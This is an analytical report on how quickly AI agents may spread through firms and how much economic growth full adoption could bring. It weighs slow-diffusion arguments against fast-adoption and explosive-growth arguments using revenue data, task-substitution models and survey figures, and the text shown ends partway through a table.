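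Narayanan and Kapoor argued that better models do not remove the need to program everything around them. Their example was social media recommendation systems, which can involve a million lines of code. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, responds that agents now write much of this kind of code, including about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about unwritten knowledge is a partial answer, since an agent can't follow an office custom it hasn't been told about. But new employees don't know the customs either, and learn them by asking and being corrected. How long an agent would take to learn them depends on how much it learns from each correction. The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and concludes that the decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data.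 Neither the guide nor the 2026 essay answers this argument directly.

The guide does answer a more general version, saying that AI systems cannot get past external bottlenecks by improving their own technical design. An accounting agent, for example, could write the software that connects it to the bank, but someone at the firm still has to give it access to the account. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same.

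### Competition

Competition may force cautious firms to adopt AI sooner than they would like. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that startups, lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt AI first and outcompete the rest.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the record of self-driving cars to argue that poorly controlled AI will usually be bad business. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, became the leader in safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that regulation can end a race to cut corners by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Tesla is a less clear case, because it also took an aggressive approach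 and they leave open how much this will hurt the company.

Four companies in one industry are limited evidence, and a crash on a public road is unusually visible. An accounting agent's mistakes may go unnoticed for months, so the market would punish a careless firm much more slowly. The reply also addresses only reckless firms. A new accounting firm could check its agents' work carefully and still move faster than its rivals because it has no old procedures to replace. The 2026 essay mentions investors who plan to buy dental and accounting practices and rebuild them around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that this may be hype and that it is too early to tell.

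### Systems that can replace a worker

Firms might have little need to reorganise if an agent could do a person's whole job. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some researchers expect advanced AI systems to function as "drop-in remote workers". A firm could give such a system an employee's login, job description and manager. Other employees could carry on much as before, and the firm would already know how to use the system from its experience of managing people.

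Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reply that such a system won't come soon. They set out this position in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), which they wrote with three *AI 2027* authors. The five define "strong AGI" as a system that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed strong AGI within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can build it by scaling up language models alone, because it would need long experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

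This reply does not address systems that fall between today's agents and strong AGI. A system could be good enough to replace an invoice clerk, or many kinds of remote worker, long before it could do virtually everything. The radiology case suggests that employers may keep people even where AI performs well, and the law may require someone to be responsible for mistakes. But neither point shows that a firm would have to redesign its work before it could use such a system.

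### What would count against the view by 2030

Narayanan and Kapoor do not offer year-by-year scenarios, and many possible developments before 2030 would fit both their view and that of the *AI 2027* team. In *Common Ground*, both sides thought that AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that the world in early 2029 would probably look basically as it did in 2025, so seeing little change by then would do little to confirm the slow view.

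If strong AGI arrived and came into wide use by 2030, that would refute this view. Less dramatic evidence could also count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that diffusion will remain slow where errors have serious consequences, so they would be wrong if many hospitals or courts let modern AI systems make important decisions without human approval by 2030. Their account of software would be weaker if small teams with agents produced several times as much widely used software per engineer, because agents would then have sped up deciding what to build and delivering it, as well as writing code. And if new firms built around agents took a large share of the market from established ones in several industries, competition would have overcome much of the organisational delay.

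Generative AI's share of work hours can help test how fast it is spreading. Suppose the share was 3.5% in August 2024, the top of the survey's range, and could eventually reach 100%. If it follows an S-curve that takes 29 years to climb from 10% to 90%, it would be about 7.5% at the end of 2029. If that climb takes 11 years, it would be about 24%. But if the share was only 0.5% in 2024, the bottom of the range, it would reach just 4% even on the faster curve. A low share in 2029 could therefore fit either speed, but a share above 25% would be hard to reconcile with a spread over several decades.

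Hours of use will also become a worse measure as agents improve, because an agent can work all afternoon on an instruction that took a minute to write. A better measure would combine depth of use with how much of the agents' work people still check.

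## The case that agents will spread faster than any earlier technology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that organisations slow the spread of AI, but he expects delays of months or a few years, not decades. He said this in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel, a podcaster who also writes about AI, thinks that a capable enough agent would meet hardly any delay, and that firms use today's agents so little because the agents can't yet do most of the work.

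### Amodei's two exponentials

Amodei described fast growth in both the models' ability and, after a lag, their adoption. He called what he saw among Anthropic's customers "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". His main evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which he said had grown about tenfold a year since 2023. He expected that growth to slow somewhat in 2026.

He illustrates the lag with Claude Code, which a programmer can install and use at once. In a large company, lawyers must review it, security and compliance staff must approve it, and someone must set up accounts and permissions. Executives have to decide whether it is worth, say, $50 million, then explain the decision to managers two levels down, who plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Old software can also cause delays. If a firm has a program that checks code before release, the agent may be able to rewrite that program,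 but someone has to tell the agent to do it.

As a result, startups and keen individual programmers adopt Claude Code many months before a large food company does. But Amodei told Patel that big banks and drug companies were adopting it much faster than they usually adopt new technology, and that many had taken shortcuts in purchasing because they found it so productive. They had moved more slowly when Anthropic offered only direct access to its models. A firm has to go through most of these steps only once, and none requires a new factory or new wires.

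Amodei is less sure about the lag for much stronger systems. He had a hunch, at about even odds, that AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners would exist within one to three years. He thought trillions of dollars in yearly revenue might follow a year or two after that, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. His example of slow diffusion was the polio vaccine, which still hasn't reached some of the remotest places after 50 years, but he expects most uses of AI to spread more easily than the vaccine did.

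Amodei's forecasting record suggests that adoption is the harder of the two curves to predict. In 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In the interview he said only that this had happened in some places, including at Anthropic and among many users of its models. Anthropic has also been cautious in its spending. It has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, and Amodei said that buying enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue at the end of 2027 would bankrupt the company if growth came a year late. This caution doesn't contradict his forecast, since a prudent company might hold back even if it thought such growth likely, but it shows that he has not risked the company on tenfold growth continuing.

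### Why agents could spread faster

A wholesaler with 400 invoices to reconcile already has the computers, internet connection and accounting software that an agent needs, so agents can spread without the new wiring that electricity and the telephone required. It can pay for the agent by the month or by use, and cancel if it fails. It can also try the agent on a few suppliers first, much as Iowa's farmers tried hybrid corn on part of their land.

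A clerk can give an AI agent instructions in plain language. Older business software usually required training, or a programmer to automate anything unusual. The clerk still has to learn what the agent does badly and how to check its work, but can start using it on the first day.

An agent can also do part of its own installation. Once someone gives it access, it can read an accounting program's manual, connect the program to the bank records, run a test and fix what fails.

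After that, the supplier can improve every user's agent at once by replacing the model behind the service. The wholesaler doesn't have to buy or install anything. Hybrid corn, by contrast, reached Alabama only after breeders had developed local seed. A faulty update can also reach every customer on the same day.

All four mechanisms lower the full price of using an agent, including setup and checking. If the spread in firms' gains (s) is 1 and the full price halves every year, the formula b = c/s gives a b of 0.69, and adoption takes 6.3 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If the price falls by three quarters every year, the climb takes 3.2 years.

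These speeds require every part of the price to keep falling. Suppose running the agent accounts for half of the full price, and legal review and checking account for the other half. Even if running it became free, the full price would only halve, and adoption would soon stall unless agents also needed less review and checking. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on how quickly firms come to trust agents, as well as on better and cheaper models.

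### The comparison with new employees

"Diffusion is cope", Patel told Amodei, using slang for a comforting excuse. Patel (2025) had already made the argument at more length in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies hire people all the time, even though they can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, a bad choice is expensive, and a new employee may take months to become useful.

An agent as able as a person would avoid most of this trouble. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes and pick up what other copies of the same model had learned. A firm that was happy with one copy could start another. Firms should therefore take on such agents more readily than they hire people. In the interview, Patel put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. Since firms spend only a tiny fraction of that on AI, he concludes that today's models are not as able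 as people.

Patel thinks AI can't yet learn on the job as well as people do. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image-recognition problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. But the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares slides, and the next small task would need its own training. A person picks up hundreds of such skills from a few corrections. Patel thinks AI may need another five to ten years to learn the way a person does. He therefore expects agents to transform the economy later than Amodei does, although he thinks they would spread faster once they were good enough.

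The comparison with hiring leaves out how much firms and governments have already done to make hiring possible. Human workers are covered by employment contracts, references, professional licences, insurance and liability law, and every firm has managed people before. Few of these arrangements exist for agents. Many skilled immigrants don't join the economy immediately, although the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Patel quotes, asks how they manage to. Foreign-trained doctors, for example, often have to requalify before they can practise, however good they are. Copies of an agent also share its weaknesses, so a firm that starts a hundred of them may get the same mistake a hundred times.

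Patel's wage comparison has a further problem, because low spending on AI doesn't have to mean that agents do little work. An agent that did $100 of work for $10 could replace a lot of labour while bringing in little revenue. Patel also overstated the gap when he wrote in December 2025 that the AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. Anthropic and OpenAI were then earning revenue at a combined rate of about $29 billion a year. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports Anthropic's estimate that the world's knowledge workers produced $40 trillion of value in 2025, which is about 1,400 times that revenue, or three orders of magnitude more. By autumn 2026 the ratio had fallen to about 300.

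### Missing ability or slow organisations

Amodei and Patel both think that an agent as good as a skilled employee would spread within years. Amodei agreed that no such system exists yet, and Patel accepted that organisations might cause a slight delay. But Amodei thinks there is a large gap between what today's agents could usefully do and what firms let them do, while Patel thinks the gap is much smaller.

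Experience in programming supports Amodei's view. He said that engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at the company, because it can learn what it needs by reading the existing code. Patel replied that code is an unusually complete written record of what a newcomer has to know, and that few other jobs have such a record. Amodei conceded part of Patel's case, saying that agents' unreliable use of ordinary computer programs was holding back deployment, although their score on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months.

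One way to separate the two causes would be to stop improving the models and see how use changes. If legal review and staff rollout are the main obstacles, use of the same model should keep growing for years as more firms complete them. If the models' ability is the obstacle, use should level off once people have found the jobs the model can do, and rise again only when a better one appears. Suppliers release new models too often for anyone to run this test on the whole economy, but it could work in a firm that keeps the same model for a year or more.

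Large companies adopt Claude Code months later than startups do, although both can buy the same product, so organisations cause some of the delay. But Patel, who has no corporate bureaucracy in his way, has tried for years to build AI tools for his podcast and still hires people for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He rates the models' work at seven out of ten and says he can't coach them to do better, as he could an employee. These two cases suggest that organisations are the larger obstacle in programming, while the models' limited ability is the larger obstacle in jobs that depend on unwritten taste. Both cases are anecdotes from people with a position to defend.

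How a firm's staff use an agent after it passes legal and security review also helps show whether the review was the main obstacle. It probably was if they quickly hand the agent whole jobs, but not if they use it for only a few small tasks.

### The revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies usually give their revenue as a run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion by July 2026, which Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* equates to sales of about $5.4 billion a month.

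Anthropic has grown much faster than it planned. Its target for 2026 was a revenue run rate of $20 billion, or $26 billion at best, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026) reported that the company had passed $30 billion by April. The run rate was $81 billion as of October 31, according to a company filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

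OpenAI's latest figures are less certain. Its finance chief put the run rate above $20 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CFO says annualised revenue crosses US$20 billion in 2025* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put it at nearly $70 billion in late September 2026. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. The two reports may define revenue differently. None of the run rates in the table is audited.

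| Company | Date | Run rate | Who states it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | End of 2023 | $0.1 billion | Amodei | Patel |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | $1 billion | Amodei | Patel |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | nearly $7 billion | Anthropic | Newsmax |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic | Asianet Newsable |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | over $30 billion | Anthropic | Asianet Newsable |
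| Anthropic | July 2026 | $65 billion | Press reports | Morningstar |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | Anthropic, to the SEC | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | December 2024 | about $5.5 billion | OpenAI | Newsmax |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | $10 billion | OpenAI | Newsmax |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | over $20 billion | OpenAI's finance chief | Reuters |
| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources | Mills |
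| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Press report | EconoTimes |

Anthropic has also published its actual sales in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025. Auditors must check the annual accounts in a US prospectus, so these figures are more reliable than the run rates.

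Actual yearly sales are also much lower than run rates. When sales grow steadily tenfold over a year, the year's total is 0.9/ln 10, or 39%, of the year-end run rate. Anthropic's actual sales were 41% of its year-end run rate in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 51% in 2025. Comparing a fast-growing AI company's run rate with another company's yearly sales therefore makes the AI company look about twice as large as it was, or more. A run rate also doesn't guarantee future sales. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, note that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time.

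Anthropic's growth has slowed since the spring. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives sales of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. That is an increase of 47%, compared with about 144% from the first quarter to the second. Between July and October the run rate rose by about a quarter. At that pace it would grow 2.4-fold in a year, well short of tenfold. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weak third quarter largely to rivals' better models. If so, some customers may only have switched suppliers, and Mills reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled between July and late September. One company's revenue is therefore a poor guide to how fast agents are spreading overall.

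### What the revenue says about diffusion

Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models for programming, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Claude Code alone had a run rate of nearly $1 billion in October 2025, about a seventh of the company's total. This understates the share from programming, because other coding tools also pay to use Anthropic's models. One of them, Cursor, had a run rate of $500 million by June 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) warns that the company's revenue base would narrow if business spending on coding levelled off. The fast growth is good evidence that agents can spread quickly among programmers, who work with written records and can test the results, but much weaker evidence that they can do so in hospitals or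 among wholesalers.

Most of the growth seems to come from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Total revenue had grown about thirteenfold, so those customers would account for roughly two thirds of it if both figures use the same basis. This fits Amodei's picture of large firms that approve an agent once and then extend it to more staff. It doesn't rule out Patel's explanation, because the models also improved that year and may have become able to do more of the work.

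The spending is still small for most large companies. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months. That minimum is less than the yearly cost of one experienced American programmer. But five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

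Spending also doesn't measure what customers produce. Most of them pay by the token, including for an agent's failed attempts. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that used Claude's answers to train their own models. Amodei's own figures show that revenue can grow much faster than output. Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly a hundredfold in two years when he told Patel that coding models were speeding up the work of AI companies by perhaps 15% to 20%.

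## How much growth full adoption could bring

Economists disagree about how much richer a country would be if every firm used agents for all the work agents can do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ more because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Those who stress weak links, meaning the unautomated tasks that limit total output, expect modest growth even if agents are everywhere. Others expect growth to exceed anything on record once machines can do nearly all work, and the same simple arithmetic can produce either result.

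### An economy with two tasks

A wholesaler has to process orders and deliver goods, and neither is worth much without the other. Imagine a whole economy made up of two such tasks, office work and deliveries, with equal weight and half of the workers on each. If y1 is the amount of office work and y2 the amount of deliveries, total output is

output = 1 / (0.5/y1 + 0.5/y2)

The economy starts by producing one unit each of office work and deliveries, so output is 1. If agents then make office work free and unlimited, the term 0.5/y1 falls to zero and output doubles to 1/0.5 = 2. Better agents can't raise output further because the number of deliveries hasn't changed.

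The office workers now have nothing to do. If they can all switch to deliveries and do them as well as the existing drivers, y2 doubles and output reaches 4.

Both gains happen only once. Improving the agents adds nothing after office work is free, and no workers are left to move into deliveries once everyone makes them. From then on, output per person grows only as fast as people get better at deliveries.

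In practice, agents would make office work cheaper before making it free, and some people would keep doing office work. The table shows output at different stages, calculated with the same formula.

| Office work done per hour | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if workers move to where they add most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times as much | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 10 times as much | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 3.31 |
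| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

As agents improve, growth depends more on how quickly displaced workers take up other work. If agents only double what an office worker gets done, total output is almost the same whether or not anyone changes jobs. But if they make office work free, output doubles again once the displaced workers have moved into other jobs. To change jobs, a clerk may have to get a licence, move house or accept lower pay. If all the clerks changed jobs within five years, that extra doubling would add about 15% a year to output. If they took twenty years, it would add 3.5% a year. A survey of firms would show full adoption of agents in both cases.

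### Weak links in the American economy

Deliveries are the bottleneck in this example. The economist William Baumol described the same problem in 1967. Industries whose productivity rises fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up a larger share. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applied this to AI and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

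*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, quantifies this idea. The most important number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily an economy can replace one task with more of another. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. The two-task formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. At 1 or more, making a single task free would make output infinite, which is one reason to think the true elasticity is below 1.

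Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They cite studies of how easily firms substitute machines for labour, which give elasticities of about 0.3 to 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks.

If machines make a set of tasks free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

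(1 / (1 − s)) ^ (σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of national income that those tasks earned beforehand and σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by less than 1% if it is 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti also consider the tasks a remote worker could do with a computer, which they assume earn half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. Making all those tasks free would be close to full adoption of very good agents. With an elasticity of 0.3, the formula implies that this would raise GDP by 19%, although they print 18%.

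That figure assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining human work and do it equally well, the gain in the same model would be 48%. The table below adds this case and shows how much the gain would raise yearly growth, depending on how long it took to arrive. The table's figures assume a fixed stock of machines and buildings.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain in GDP if displaced workers stay idle | Gain if they all move | Added growth a year if they all move, over 10 years | The same over 30 years |
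| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 19% | 48% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.75 | 238% | 368% | 16.7 points | 5.3 points |

Even with Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity, a gain of 48% in ten years would be extraordinary for a country whose income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Weak links limit the total gain, but growth stays modest only if the gain also arrives slowly or the displaced workers don't find other work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes a recent article by Jones, assumes the gain will arrive over a few decades. The claim of modest growth therefore depends partly on the assumption that AI will spread slowly.

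Modest total growth can also hide large changes in particular industries. Coey (2025) argues that living standards could rise a great deal while Baumol's problem keeps the growth rate low, and that productivity in each sector matters more than the total.

### How the limit can disappear

Now suppose that machines do a share a of all tasks and people do the rest. The formula becomes

output = 1 / (a/y1 + (1 − a)/y2)

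If the machines' tasks are free and y2 stays at 1, output is 1/(1 − a). Automating half of the tasks gives 2, as before, automating 90% gives 10, and automating 99% gives 100. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies output by 10, as much as the first 90% did. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises only 2.7-fold at 90% and 7.2-fold at 99%, but the gains still have no upper limit as a approaches 1. When a reaches 1, the term for human work drops out and output equals y1, so it can grow as fast as machines can.

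This is the core of the case for explosive growth, meaning growth many times faster than any country has sustained. But the formula only removes the limit, and three other things have to happen before growth becomes explosive.

Machines have to do physical work as well. An agent that works through software can't deliver the wholesaler's goods, so a country could give agents all its office work and still be limited by how much its drivers, builders and nurses can do. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Without capable robots, even full adoption of agents brings only the one-off gains above.

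Owners also have to reinvest what the machines produce. If machines do everything, their number grows each year by

share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − wear

In Jones and Tonetti's figures for the United States, 20% of output is invested, each dollar of machines and buildings produces about $0.40 of output a year, and 5% of those machines and buildings wears out annually. Under full automation, these figures imply growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, about as fast as the American economy grows now. Full automation would therefore not cause explosive growth if machines were no more productive than today's. If a robot that cost $10,000 did $20,000 worth of work a year, the same calculation would give 35% growth. In their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that fully automating production would dramatically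 raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines.

The third requirement is that machines keep getting more productive, which automated research could help achieve. If research raised output per dollar of machines by 5% a year from today's $0.40, the stock of machines would grow by 3% a year at first and by about 30% a year after three decades. Trammell and Korinek find that automated research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. Research has weak links too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

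### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have made the most detailed case for explosive growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they gave three reasons to expect it, weighed nine counterarguments and reached a hedged conclusion. They later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They also discussed growth above 30% a year with Patel, who has invested in the company.

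They argue that growth is slow today because people do most of the work and make most of the discoveries, machines can't easily replace them, and their numbers grow slowly. China grew by 10% or more a year for long periods by adding machines and factories, building skills and adopting new technology, but its workforce grew far more slowly. With AI, a country could expand its workforce and its capital at the same time. Each rise in output would then pay for more AI workers, more machines and more research.

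Besiroglu calls the idea of an "intelligence explosion" misleading, much as "horsepower explosion" would be a misleading name for the Industrial Revolution. He and Erdil think much technological progress comes from building and using things, not from research alone. For example, nobody in 2005 had a design for the solar panels of 2025, and manufacturers improved panels by making and selling more of them. Electric light also depended on power stations and power lines. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect growth to require the whole economy to expand, including chip factories and their suppliers, and doubt that a cluster of robot factories in a desert could produce it alone.

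That strengthens the argument in one way, because it doesn't rely on AI researchers improving themselves inside a laboratory. But it also ties growth to construction, supply chains and permits, which have all been slow in the past. Erdil expects regulation to be the main obstacle, but he argues that people judge how much regulation can delay by looking at housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, which were worth far less than general automation would be. Countries would respond differently, and he expects those that allowed wide use of AI to pull ahead.

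The reply is reasonable for a country deciding whether to allow automation at all, but less convincing for a single step in production, such as a judge's signature or a safety inspection. An economy with strong reasons to automate can still keep such steps for people, and by the weak-link argument, just a few could slow the rest.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns the optimistic argument into a model that others can run. It links investment in computing power to AI ability, AI ability to the automation of tasks, and automation to output, which then funds further investment. It includes some bottlenecks, such as resources in fixed supply. But it represents the relation between human and AI work with a single fixed number, and leaves out laws that might reserve certain jobs for people. *GATE* acknowledges both simplifications, which leave the model least complete where supporters of the weak-link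 view expect the delay.

Erdil did not expect AI to be able to do literally everything that people can do remotely until about 2045, and Besiroglu said he would shorten that forecast by about five years or 20%. Both think many jobs are harder to automate than they look. Booking flights, for example, is only a small part of a travel agent's job.

### Explosive growth in the weak-link model

Jones and Tonetti's own model can also produce explosive growth. Automation in the model leads to more new ideas, which improve machines, which then take over more tasks. Weak links slow this process but don't necessarily stop it.

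Jones and Tonetti ran the model at two speeds. In the slower version, machines improve and take over tasks at the average pace of American private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the faster version, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model can't be a guide to that period, but the two versions show that the outcome depends strongly on the speed of automation.

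In Jones's May 2026 slides, growth reaches 13% in a revised version of the fast simulation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, dates that 13% to 2040 and argues that growth would be at least 30% by then, mainly because automation would come earlier than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

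In the slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti compared a case in which people always keep 3% of tasks with one in which machines eventually do everything. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Unless automation goes much faster than it has so far, then, whether some jobs will always need a human would hardly affect growth in the lifetimes of today's adults.

Jones and Tonetti also give a rough test of whether growth will eventually explode, for the case in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. With their figures, it does so if

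(0.5 + x / (1 − σ)) / 3 > 1

Here x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5 is the percentage by which people improve at their own tasks each year, and the 3 is the current annual percentage growth of total output. With an elasticity of 0.3, x has to exceed 1.75% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that x is 1.7% for private business, just under that threshold, and about 4% for the computer industry.

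Even at the computer industry's pace, which is above the threshold, the model takes about 40 years to reach the explosion. The slower version, just below the threshold, would still reach growth of 19% a year in the very long run. In this model, the weak links mainly determine how long the acceleration takes.

### The shrinking income of computers

The best evidence for weak links comes from computers. According to Conversable Economist, Jones estimates that the computing power on an ordinary desk is about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%.

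The two-task formula predicts a fall of this kind. Office work at first earns half of all income. If agents get ten times as much of it done and nobody changes jobs, its share drops to 9%. At a hundred times as much, its share drops to 1%. Office work becomes cheap as it becomes abundant, and the income goes to whoever does the scarce work. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, firms would have shifted to methods that used ever more computing, and computing's share of income would have risen.

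Supporters of explosive growth can reply that these faster computers did more of the calculations that computers already did, while people still had to do the rest of the work. AI that could take over that work would be a different kind of improvement, and computers' share of income so far can't show how much it would add.

Jones and Tonetti's history of automation gives this reply some support. They calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity in private business would have disappeared. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023. Most of the productivity growth came from giving machines new tasks, so an AI that took on new tasks much faster than earlier machines could raise growth even if the elasticity stayed low.

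### What to measure

The two sides could settle much of their disagreement by measuring how easily tasks substitute for one another and how fast machines are taking over the remaining human tasks.

The wholesaler's accounts could give a little evidence on the elasticity of substitution between office work and the firm's other inputs. If agents halve the cost of office work and its share of the firm's total costs falls, the elasticity is below 1. If the share rises because the firm uses much more office work in place of other inputs, the elasticity is above 1. The share has to include spending on both people and agents, because spending on agents alone would rise as they replaced clerks. For the same reason, Anthropic's revenue growth can't measure the elasticity.

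The elasticity may also change over time. For example, customers who won't pay for a driver might accept a collection point, which reduces the need for deliveries. Firms have more time to find such alternatives over twenty years than over two. *GATE* and Jones and Tonetti's model both use a constant elasticity, so neither captures this.

The automated share is harder to measure. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises sources, to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in different years. Its estimates for private business were 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The list includes only tasks that already existed in 1950, so the last figure does not mean that machines do 81% of today's work. The results depend heavily on these estimates. If automation proceeded at half the estimated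 speed, the minimum gap between machines' and people's annual rates of improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, which is too small to show that machines improved much faster than people.

Still, the estimates give a sense of how much automation would have to speed up to produce explosive growth. At 1.7% a year, the pace of American business since 1950, machines need about 41 years to take over half of the remaining human tasks. At the computer industry's pace of 4%, they need about 17. For people's share of tasks to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2045, the year Erdil expects AI to handle all remote work, machines would have to take over about 13% of the remaining tasks every year. That is nearly eight times the pace of American business and about three times that of the computer industry.

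## How quickly firms are taking up agents

Agents can speed up an economy only after firms adopt them, and statistics offices have so far mostly asked firms whether they use AI at all. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, recommends the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) as the best estimate of AI use among American firms. Every two weeks, the bureau sends the survey to 200,000 firms from a sample of 1.2 million, and about 20,000 reply. The mix of small and large firms that reply is nearly the same as in the country as a whole.

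In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of firms with employees used AI in some part of the business. The figure was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which lists every reading. These figures count firms that use AI at all, including chatbots, so a bank with an agent in every department counts the same as a café whose owner asked ChatGPT to improve the menu.

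### Large firms and small ones

The national rate mostly reflects very small firms, because there are so many of them. The table combines Allen's figures for firms and jobs with rates of AI use from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The rates are averages of six surveys ending in early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Share of these firms using AI |
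| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 21–24% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
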